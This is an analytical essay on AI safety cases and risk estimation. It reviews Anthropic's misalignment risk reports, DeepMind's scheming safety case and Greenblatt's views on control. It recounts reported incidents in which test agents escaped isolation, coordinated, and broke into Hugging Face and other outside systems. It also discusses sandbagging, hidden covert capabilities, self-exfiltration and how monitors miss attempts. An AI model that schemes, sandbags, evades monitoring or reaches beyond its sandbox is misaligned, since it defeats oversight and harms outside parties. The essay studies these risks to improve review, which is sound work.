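The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the argument implies, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Further review is therefore more useful than refining the argument to imply a lower risk. Halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve the total risk, while refining the argument until it implied one in a trillion would hardly change it.

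Ord and colleagues used the particle collider in Geneva as their test case. An argument that it can't destroy the Earth could fail because the physical theory is wrong, the model leaves something out, or someone miscalculated.

The hardest term to estimate is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$. A bridge may stand even if the proof that it is safe contains a mistake. Most people would think one in 1,000 far too high a probability for a collider destroying the Earth, even if every published safety argument were wrong. For a severe failure by an untested AI agent, one in 1,000 may be too low. The formula doesn't provide this probability, so the assessor has to state how likely they would think the failure is without the argument.

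In the hacking test, the assessor already has an answer to that. Before any decoy trials, the upper bound on the annual chance of serious harm was 4.7%. After 358 clean trials it was 0.04%, provided that the agent didn't recognise the decoy. If there is a 10% chance that it did, and the trials are then worthless, the bound becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.04\% + 0.1 \times 4.7\% \approx 0.5\%.$$

That is more than ten times the figure in the register and moves the entry up a likelihood band, but it is still below the 1% in the top claim. The claim would fail only if the chance that the agent recognised the decoy were above about 20%, so the developer doesn't need to know that chance exactly.

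By the same reasoning, 95% confidence gives little assurance against a catastrophe. If a developer is 95% confident that a risk is below one in a million, but the risk would be one in 100 if the developer were wrong, the overall risk is about one in 2,000.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed public arguments that a severe AI failure is unlikely. It has the same parts as a formal safety case for a single release, with eight numbered claims, evidence for each and a list of limitations. But it covers the risk from Anthropic's models as a whole, including one more capable than any the company had released.

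The longest part deals with misalignment. Anthropic counts a model's internal reasoning as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, and if it could plausibly affect what the model does. The worry is that a model with a lot of access inside an important organisation would use it to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic names eight pathways:

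- holding back effort on safety research in general
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- hiding backdoors in code to help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
- running inside the company without permission
- undermining research at other AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments.

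The total risk is then a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{known}} + R_{\text{pervasive}} + R_{\text{context}} + R_{\text{other pathways}} + R_{\text{engineered}}.$$

The first three terms cover the eight pathways. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Another term covers pathways that Anthropic hasn't named, and one more covers misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately introduced.

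Anthropic divides each of the first three terms into the probability of the misalignment, the expected harm if it exists, and the share of that harm that is not prevented. This resembles the chain of steps in the hacking test, except that Anthropic gives its ratings in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Would someone prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
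| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low | Likely |

Anthropic rates the risk from unnamed pathways and from deliberate engineering as low.

A reader can't multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely". If "very unlikely" means 10%, the most the IPCC's scale allows, and "somewhat likely" to be prevented means 60%, the chance of pervasive misalignment that nobody stops is 4%. If "very unlikely" means one in 10,000, the chance is 0.004%. The higher figure would alarm most boards, but the lower one might not. Nobody could defend a figure as precise as 0.3% for unknown misalignment, but a range next to each rating, even one spanning a factor of 100, would show which of these Anthropic means.

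### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's overall risk rating has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) used nearly the same words. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported calling the risk "very low", but chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. In effect, Anthropic applied the reasoning behind Ord and colleagues' formula without the numbers. The risk is very low if the argument is sound, but allowing for the chance that it isn't raises the total.

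Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means one in 10,000, or 0.01%, and that the incidents convince Anthropic its argument has a 5% chance of being badly wrong. If the risk is 2% when the argument is badly wrong, the total risk is about 0.11%. That is about 11 times the original figure, although no step in the argument has changed.

Mowshowitz thinks the overall risk must be at least "low", not "very low", because it includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rates as low. He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium", and adds that nobody has strictly defined these terms. Without definitions, it is hard to tell how far apart the two assessments are.

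### What follows from seeing nothing wrong

Much of the case depends on Anthropic having looked for severe misalignment and not found it. This is evidence against severe misalignment only to the extent that Anthropic would have noticed it if it were there. Suppose an assessor gave pervasive misalignment a 10% probability before the search. Bayes' theorem gives the probability after a search that finds nothing.

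| Chance of noticing the misalignment if it exists | Probability that it exists after nobody notices any |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

A thorough search cuts the probability by a factor of about 18, but a poor one barely changes it. This is why Anthropic's first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", matters so much. Covert capabilities are the ability to deliberately get around the methods people use to check on models. The top row applies if the claim is true, but the bottom row may apply if it is false.

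If the assessor is 80% confident in the claim, the probability of pervasive misalignment is about 2.4%. More than four-fifths of that comes from the case in which the models do have strong covert capabilities, which is also the case where the rest of the evidence is least reliable.

Anthropic supports the claim with tests showing that its models are poor at things like reasoning without revealing it and disguising their actions. But a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in the tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations, along with the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so as models improve.

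Anthropic bases its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" on four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to be misaligned, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. It concludes from two of the arguments that such misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic can combine them into a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start at even and each independent argument cuts them to a third of their previous value. Four independent arguments bring the odds down to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four are the same evidence in different forms, the odds fall only once, to 1 to 3, and the probability is 25%.

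These arguments are presumably only partly independent. The argument from earlier models assumes that Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and the argument from tests assumes that the current models didn't hide it. Both depend on the claim about covert capabilities. The training experiments are more independent because researchers knew the misalignment was there and could see what it looked like. But the experiments can't show that accidental misalignment would look the same.

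### Stopping a failure that nobody noticed

Anthropic also argues that it would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned. For most harms from its own use of the models, it argues that a misaligned model would have to try several times, that some of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, that the monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then act.

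Repetition helps a great deal if the attempts are independent. If the monitoring catches 20% of attempts, the chance of catching at least one in ten is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

If the attempts are all alike, a monitor that misses one will probably miss the rest, and the chance stays near 20%. A model that chose when to make its attempts would make them even less independent. Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic would notice, since its models had already reached real companies' systems during tests without anyone realising at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents, and that a fourth was in transcripts the scan had missed.

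The weakest step concerns unknown pervasive misalignment, where Anthropic says only that it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks even that is too optimistic. Such misalignment would already have escaped Anthropic's tests and monitoring, so the same monitoring is unlikely to stop the resulting harm. The mistake here is to estimate each step in a chain as an average over all cases. Monitoring may catch most misaligned behaviour, but this step depends on how much it catches of the kind it has so far missed.

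### Are eight pathways enough?

The seventh claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so pathways outside the list add little risk. It serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category and is an improvement on leaving unnamed pathways out of the total. But Anthropic supports it mostly by saying that staff thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these pathways. That is a reason to think the list contains the obvious pathways, though it is weak evidence about how much risk the others add.

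Mowshowitz rejects the claim. If a developer lists eight dangers and designs a safeguard for each, success against those eight is a poor guide to how the developer would handle a ninth. It would be a better guide if the eight were a fair sample of dangers nobody had prepared for, just as teachers learn more from an exam when students haven't seen the questions.

Another reason for doubt is that the list of pathways did not change. The February report had the same eight, and also discussed others under a separate heading. Between the two reports, Anthropic learned of incidents serious enough to raise its overall rating, but it did not add a pathway. As Mowshowitz notes, the company cited cybersecurity incidents even though no part of the argument's structure deals directly with cybersecurity. If the events that most changed the assessors' minds don't fit the list, it is hard to accept that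 what the list omits is unimportant.

The threat model's scope also changed. In February, Anthropic included harm from "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but the August version excludes honest mistakes. The invented break-in is a borderline case. An agent that attacks a real firm because it sincerely believes the firm is fictional has made an honest mistake, but one that ignores clear signs that the firm is real might count as misaligned. Anthropic may have good reasons for studying deliberate harm separately, but the database is stolen in both cases, so an assessor who copied the August definition would need to cover mistakes elsewhere in the assessment.

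Anthropic argues that deliberately engineered misalignment would be hard to plant without detection, and that few people with the necessary access would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that someone might plant it without wanting a catastrophe. An employee might secretly train a model to favour a particular company or cause, and the change might have much worse effects than the employee intended.

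Outside reviewers have examined parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, without further access to the company's evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. A review of this kind can find gaps in the reasoning but can't establish whether the tests and monitoring worked as described.

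METR had much more access when it reviewed a different part, on AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because Anthropic set that threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which would be a sign of danger to come and not a catastrophe in itself. A board told only that the risk was low would not learn that the models may have crossed the threshold.

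### The dispute over high assurance

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that the problem starts in developers' safety frameworks, before anyone writes a safety case. It reviews frameworks from five developers and finds that they mostly list risks and guard against them, without estimating the total risk. The paper compares managing AI risk to crossing a minefield. A developer should avoid the mines it can detect and get better at detecting them, but it also needs a way to avoid the mines it can't yet detect. The paper finds that the frameworks do best at avoiding known dangers and offer almost nothing for unknown ones.

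Collman and colleagues' main example is an AI that is extremely good at persuasion. Anthropic's framework at the time left persuasion out because it was not well enough understood, despite the rule against skipping any threat that carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues would accept leaving it out on the grounds that the risk is below some stated level. But a poor understanding of the threat is a reason to expect a wider range of outcomes, the worst of which may be very bad.

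That criticism is still sound, although the developers have since replaced several of the frameworks. The remedy is more debatable. Collman and colleagues want developers to quantify all sources of risk, including those nobody has thought of, even if the numbers are guesses. But nobody can measure the risk from unknown pathways. The evidence might support anything from almost zero to several per cent, and a single figure would hide that range. A developer could instead say how high this risk would have to be before it stopped, and then explain why it thinks the risk is lower. This would meet the demand for a stopping point without requiring a single estimate of the risk.

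Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that developers could make a convincing safety case for the most capable systems. One possible standard Greenblatt uses is that a company's total chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime should stay below 0.25%. If AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work arrives within four years, Greenblatt gives companies less than a 20% chance of making a case that meets a standard like this.

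One obstacle is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. Even if every source of evidence turned out well, which Greenblatt thinks is only about 15% likely, the probability of scheming might fall to around 3%. The developer would still have to reduce the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. It could try to do so with a control argument, showing that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it were scheming. But Greenblatt sees about a 40% chance that the developer couldn't achieve a tenfold reduction without becoming uncompetitive, and a 25% chance that it couldn't achieve even a fourfold reduction. The developer would also have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments.

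These are one person's degrees of belief, and the 3% depends heavily on the initial estimate of how likely scheming is. A more optimistic expert would need less evidence, but even someone who thought scheming four times less likely would end up at about 0.75%, three times the limit. Greenblatt's figures also illustrate a general problem with high assurance, which is that a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it. An 80% chance that a system is safe therefore doesn't imply an 80% chance of being able to show that it is.

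If the case fails, the company has to decide whether to stop. Greenblatt expects that companies mostly wouldn't, because finishing the case could take years and they would lose their place among the leaders if they paused that long. Greenblatt wouldn't want even a notably responsible company to pause alone, since it could use its own AI to reduce the danger from less careful rivals. If development will go ahead anyway, Greenblatt would rather researchers estimate the risk and look for clear evidence of danger than try to complete a safety case.

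Barrett and colleagues accept that credible numbers are very hard to get, but still recommend trying to assign confidence to each part of an argument. In their experience, doing so improves the argument, even if nobody should rely on the final figure. That experience comes from a small fragment of one template, and they don't measure whether safety cases prevent accidents. Mowshowitz's reaction to the August report also supports them, since a bare rating of "low" would have given critics nothing to examine. Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments and came away somewhat less confident that the risk was low, but was glad that Anthropic had published enough for readers to judge.

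The benefit depends on what the developer does with the weak steps. In the hacking test, the table of sub-claims shows that staff have practised stopping an attack only during the day. The board can order a night drill, or keep the agent switched off at night until staff have passed one, without first agreeing on whether its confidence in that claim is 60% or 90%.

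## Finding the severe failures an assessment left out

The board can order a night drill because someone noticed that every earlier drill took place during the day. But nothing prompts it to ask about a failure that nobody wrote down, or that someone wrote down and dismissed. Engineers in older industries have missed fatal dangers in both ways.

### A safety case for an aircraft that caught fire

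On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. About two years earlier the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank. He thought careful work on the safety case would have revealed the danger in time.

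The compartment did have an entry in the hazard log. BAE's engineers had rated a fuel leak there "improbable", meaning it would happen to only one or two aircraft in the fleet's lifetime. After the accident, an air force board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year. Haddon-Cave blamed the poor work partly on a belief that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork. A reviewer would have found the mistake by comparing the rating with the maintenance records, but not by checking only that the log covered every compartment.

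### How much careful teams miss

Carter and Smith (2006) measured what share of the hazards planners had identified in the written work plans for three British construction projects. The planners had identified 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a third. These were familiar kinds of work with long accident records.

Independent teams also find different failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two groups at one hospital separately list what could go wrong when staff gave patients two particular antibiotics. Only 17% of the failures appeared on both lists. Potts and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops on the same clinic for patients taking blood thinners, using a different method in each. Participants identified 61 risks in one workshop and 72 in the other, and each workshop missed more than half of the risks found in the other.

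Biologists have a way to use such an overlap. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

At most 30 risks can have been on both of the clinic's lists. With an overlap of 30, the estimated total number of risks is 61 × 72 / 30, or about 146. The workshops found 103 different risks between them, so both would have missed about 43.

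The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Both teams tend to find the obvious hazards, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high, because a team may omit a hazard that it considers outside its task. Even so, a small overlap is a good reason to doubt that either list is nearly complete.

### Reviewing DeepMind's safety case from outside

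In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of it by six outsiders. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Barrett had also worked on the seven-component confidence calculation.

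DeepMind's argument rests on two claims. The first is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. The second, based on test results, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. But if severe harm doesn't require great stealth, a model that scores poorly on stealth tests could still cause it.

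The reviewers began with what the case was supposed to cover. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition: a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the tests covered only the language model or also the tools and long-term memory it might have when deployed.

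They then wrote their own account of how the model could cause severe harm and worked out four pathways in detail. Some pathways lead directly to harm, for example through a cyberattack or a disruption of Google's services. In others, the present model weakens safety measures and a later model takes advantage. A misaligned model might weaken them deliberately, but staff could also do so by gradually relying too much on AI.

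This exercise showed that DeepMind's safety framework left out combinations of risks, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming, because it treated misuse, misalignment and AI research separately. The framework also left out harm from mistakes and from interactions between several AI systems. The reviewers concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without misalignment.

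They built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment:

- The tests are too narrow to rule out dangerous abilities, and DeepMind hasn't shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.
- DeepMind relies on human oversight without specifying it. An AI system can produce more work than people can review, and its copies may all make the same mistake.
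- Testing the product isn't enough. Aviation and medical regulators also require evidence about how an organisation designs, builds and manages its systems.

The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They also noted that developers want models to understand their situation, because models that do are more useful. DeepMind was therefore working to remove one of the limitations that its safety case relied on. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to say what behaviour would invalidate the case.

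### An update that crashed 8.5 million computers

DeepMind supported its premise about stealth by arguing that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so by analogy an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents in response.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed software incorrectly and sent more than four million unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, losing more than $460 million. In both cases one bad change went through a privileged channel and the ordinary checks failed to stop it, without anyone at the company having to hide anything.

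The CrowdStrike outage is a clear counterexample to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's case concerned scheming, but a scheming model with access to the same kind of channel could make one harmful change and let people mistake it for an accident.

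DeepMind might have a better reply if by severe harm it meant something much larger or longer-lasting, such as a model taking control of the company, which might require the model to hide many actions over months. The safety case doesn't define severe harm, so a reader can't tell whether DeepMind could give this reply. The accidents also don't show how often one bad change leads to disaster, since companies install a great many changes without disaster.

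### What the reviewers could not find out

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with it. DeepMind may therefore have done some of the analyses they report as missing without publishing them. The reviewers also couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if it was only research.

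The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural wish to confirm their own argument. This is a good way to find objections, but it is unlikely to produce a balanced estimate of risk. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

More access lets a reviewer settle some of these questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February report. Barrett and colleagues think closer contact could also have saved time, because they might have rejected the DeepMind case early and asked for the missing analysis instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

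### Should hazards come before tests?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the problem to how AI researchers have adapted the safety case. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case early in the design. They identify hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and update the case until the system is retired. AI researchers more often wait until a model exists, test it for a few dangerous capabilities and argue that it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in tests, when its safety should come from decisions engineers make throughout development.

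They warn that the result can be "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. They also object to starting with a threshold for catastrophe. Suppose a developer has trained a model towards a slightly wrong goal. If only damage in the billions of dollars counts, it is unclear whether the wrong goal is a hazard from the start or only once someone can foresee damage on that scale. An engineer would log the goal as a hazard from the start and follow what it could lead to.

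The researchers they criticise have partial answers. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote an influential early framework, focused on deployment but said developers could adapt the method to decisions about further training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss keeping a case up to date after release. Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute include steps during development and treat much of the method as an open problem. A further defence is that nobody can work out a large model's abilities from its design the way an engineer can with a bridge, so a developer has to learn a lot by testing the finished model.

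That defence justifies testing late, but not waiting until then to list hazards. Before training an agent, a developer can ask what would happen if a hacking test had an internet connection. However, Feakins and colleagues haven't shown that the older methods would find new dangers. Their worked example covers two hazards, deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, that were already on most developers' lists.

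### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events from July to September 2026 provide a partial test of the developers' lists. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

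One mundane cause was that the test included tasks that METR found were impossible because of unintended flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A reviewer looking only for malicious goals would probably not have checked how many tasks could be solved.

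OpenAI had published a small precedent in its 2024 system card for the model o1-preview, which described a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found an unintended way into the test's own infrastructure and got the answer there. OpenAI described the behaviour as benign, but also as an example of a model gathering resources when its assigned goal proved impossible. OpenAI was already tracking hacking as a dangerous capability under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but neither that version nor the 2025 one had a separate category for the danger from running a hacking test.

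The engineers who built the test environment had prepared for part of the scenario. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists uncontrolled connections to outside networks among the risks the isolation was meant to address, and says the controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. The published assessments did not include the other part, in which hundreds of agents cooperated to attack another company.

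Outside assessors had come closer. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR assessment, says METR concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission. METR also concluded that the agents couldn't make these deployments robust against a serious effort to shut them down. Anyone who read this in spring 2026 would have had good reason to ask what such agents could reach, although it didn't predict the attack on Hugging Face.

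### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. These incidents match the invented break-in apart from some details.

In its February risk report, Anthropic assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat. None of the report's eight sabotage pathways involved an agent attacking an outside company while being tested. The closest was a model copying itself out of Anthropic and operating on its own. Mowshowitz found it odd that hacking was still missing from the main threat models in August, but accepted that Anthropic might not consider it catastrophic enough by itself.

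Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for its model Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, came closer to the scenario. It reported that the model was very good at hacking, sometimes took improper actions to get around obstacles, and had sought more access during training when something blocked it. Anthropic also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

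Together, those observations describe most of the later incidents. But the update assessed six pathways, all similar to ones in the February list, and none combined a capable hacker, a difficult task and a badly configured test. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The scenario was absent from the assessment, rather than named but rated unlikely or named and prepared for, although the observations included all its main elements.

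Responsibility for the tests was also divided. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the incidents took place in environments run by third parties. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. A developer that lists only what could go wrong on its own computers will miss a contractor's mistakes.

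Published documents can't establish what people inside the company knew. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered whether anyone, inside or outside, had warned it that such an incident could happen. Anthropic needs better ways of finding scenarios if nobody had thought of this one, or better ways of getting warnings to the people who write the risk report if someone had.

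### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

In August Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping people make biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

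Anthropic had identified the danger and built a safeguard against it, but had missed a place where the safeguard needed to run. It later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A reviewer who checked only Anthropic's list of threats would not have found this omission.

The share of dangerous requests that a safeguard stops depends on its coverage as well as its accuracy. With invented numbers, a filter that catches 99% of dangerous requests but runs on only 90% of traffic will stop

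$$0.99 \times 0.90 \approx 89\%.$$

This assumes that dangerous requests are spread evenly over the traffic. If an attacker knows where the filter is off and sends all their requests there, the filter stops none of them.

Anthropic later had a model check every message people sent during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, which seems reasonable if the model flagged most of the dangerous conversations.

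Even so, Anthropic raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps existed. It is right to consider more than whether the gap did harm, because a harmless gap can still be evidence that the company doesn't know where its safeguards are running. Mowshowitz similarly argues that any particular silly mistake is unlikely, but that somebody will almost certainly make some silly mistake.

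### Judging an estimate after the event

Someone who knows about a failure can easily be unfair to the people who wrote the earlier assessments. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had been told how a historical episode ended judged that ending more likely than people who hadn't, and they were mostly unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and wrote about what had surprised her, even though she studies such risks for a living.

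A single event also doesn't show that a low estimate was wrong. Suppose an assessor lists 100 independent failures and correctly gives each a 1% chance of happening this year. The chance that at least one happens is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Critics will naturally pick out the one failure that happened. To judge the assessor fairly, they would have to look at all 100 estimates and count how many of the failures occurred.

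Similar events at several companies are stronger evidence. If four developers each had an independent 1% chance of a break-in this year, the chance of break-ins at two or more would be only about 0.06%. But developers use similar training methods and may use the same contractors. If a single shared cause accounted for all the risk, the chance would be 1%. Break-ins at two of them in one summer would be a good reason to doubt the 1% estimate, though a weaker one than if the risks were independent.

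The published assessments hadn't given the break-ins a probability. Anthropic's "very low" referred to catastrophe, and none of its four incidents was catastrophic. These events are better evidence that the assessments' lists were incomplete than that any of their ratings was wrong.

Reviewers should be just as careful when judging how OpenAI handled the warnings. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. To judge whether the June decision was careless, a reviewer would need to know what the staff could see and how many similar alerts had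 turned out to be harmless.

The decision to resume hacking tests a few days later is harder to defend. By 5 July, OpenAI's responders had found that someone or something had taken over part of the research infrastructure. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had seen it in May. At that point, the company needed only to connect two reports it already had, without predicting anything new. This account comes from OpenAI's own report, which METR didn't check because its investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

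California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. No court has ruled on the allegation, but one may have to decide how much OpenAI should have anticipated. The 2024 system card and the warnings in May and June seem to support the state's case. The isolation controls could help either side, since they show both that OpenAI had foreseen unwanted connections and that it had tried to prevent them.

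### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer should list pathways to severe harm before reading the developer's list, because people who have seen a list of plausible pathways tend to think of variations on it. If there are several reviewers, each should make a separate list before the group meets, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. A pre-mortem is a good way to start. The reviewer needs to know what the system is, who uses it, what it can reach and what counts as severe harm, and should ask for any of this information the developer hasn't supplied.

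The next step is to compare the lists. Suppose the developer of the hacking agent has 12 pathways, the reviewer has 10, and six are on both lists. Together they have found 16, and the fish-counting formula estimates a total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, so both may have missed at least four. If nine pathways had been on both lists, the developer and reviewer would have found 13 out of an estimated 13. The second result would be more reassuring, unless they had learned about AI risk from the same papers.

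For each pathway that only the reviewer found, the developer should say whether it had overlooked it, ruled it out or covered it in another document. The reviewer should also use records, wherever possible, to check pathways that the developer named and then dismissed. The relevant records were those of fuel leaks on the Nimrod, and for the hacking test they would be logs of past campaigns, including campaigns run by contractors.

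The reviewer can then look for combinations of failures. Sixteen pathways make 120 pairs, which would take ten hours to review at five minutes per pair. It makes sense to begin with pairs in which one failure disables the safeguard against the other. Mundane causes belong in this search too, because a broken test question or a forgotten setting can be half of a dangerous pair.

| First condition | Second condition | Possible result |
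|---|---|---|
| Testers turn off the agent's safeguards to measure its full ability | The network has an unnoticed internet connection | An agent without safeguards can reach outside companies |
| A task in the test is impossible | Training has rewarded the agent for never giving up | The agent looks for the answer outside the test |
| A contractor sees odd traffic | Only the developer knows what the agent can do | Nobody realises that the traffic is an attack |
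| The agent breaks into a company at night | Staff watch the tests only during the day | The attack continues for hours |

The reviewer should check where each safeguard runs as well as how well it works. The reviewer can list every place where people or programs can use the model, including contractors' systems, and ask for a recent log for each one that shows the safeguard running. A missing log doesn't prove that the safeguard is off, but the developer then knows where to look.

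How much a reviewer can find depends on their access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for a full investigation of an incident, METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A reviewer working before any incident could learn a lot with less access. Interviews may be the most useful kind, because staff can raise worries that never reached the people who wrote the assessment.

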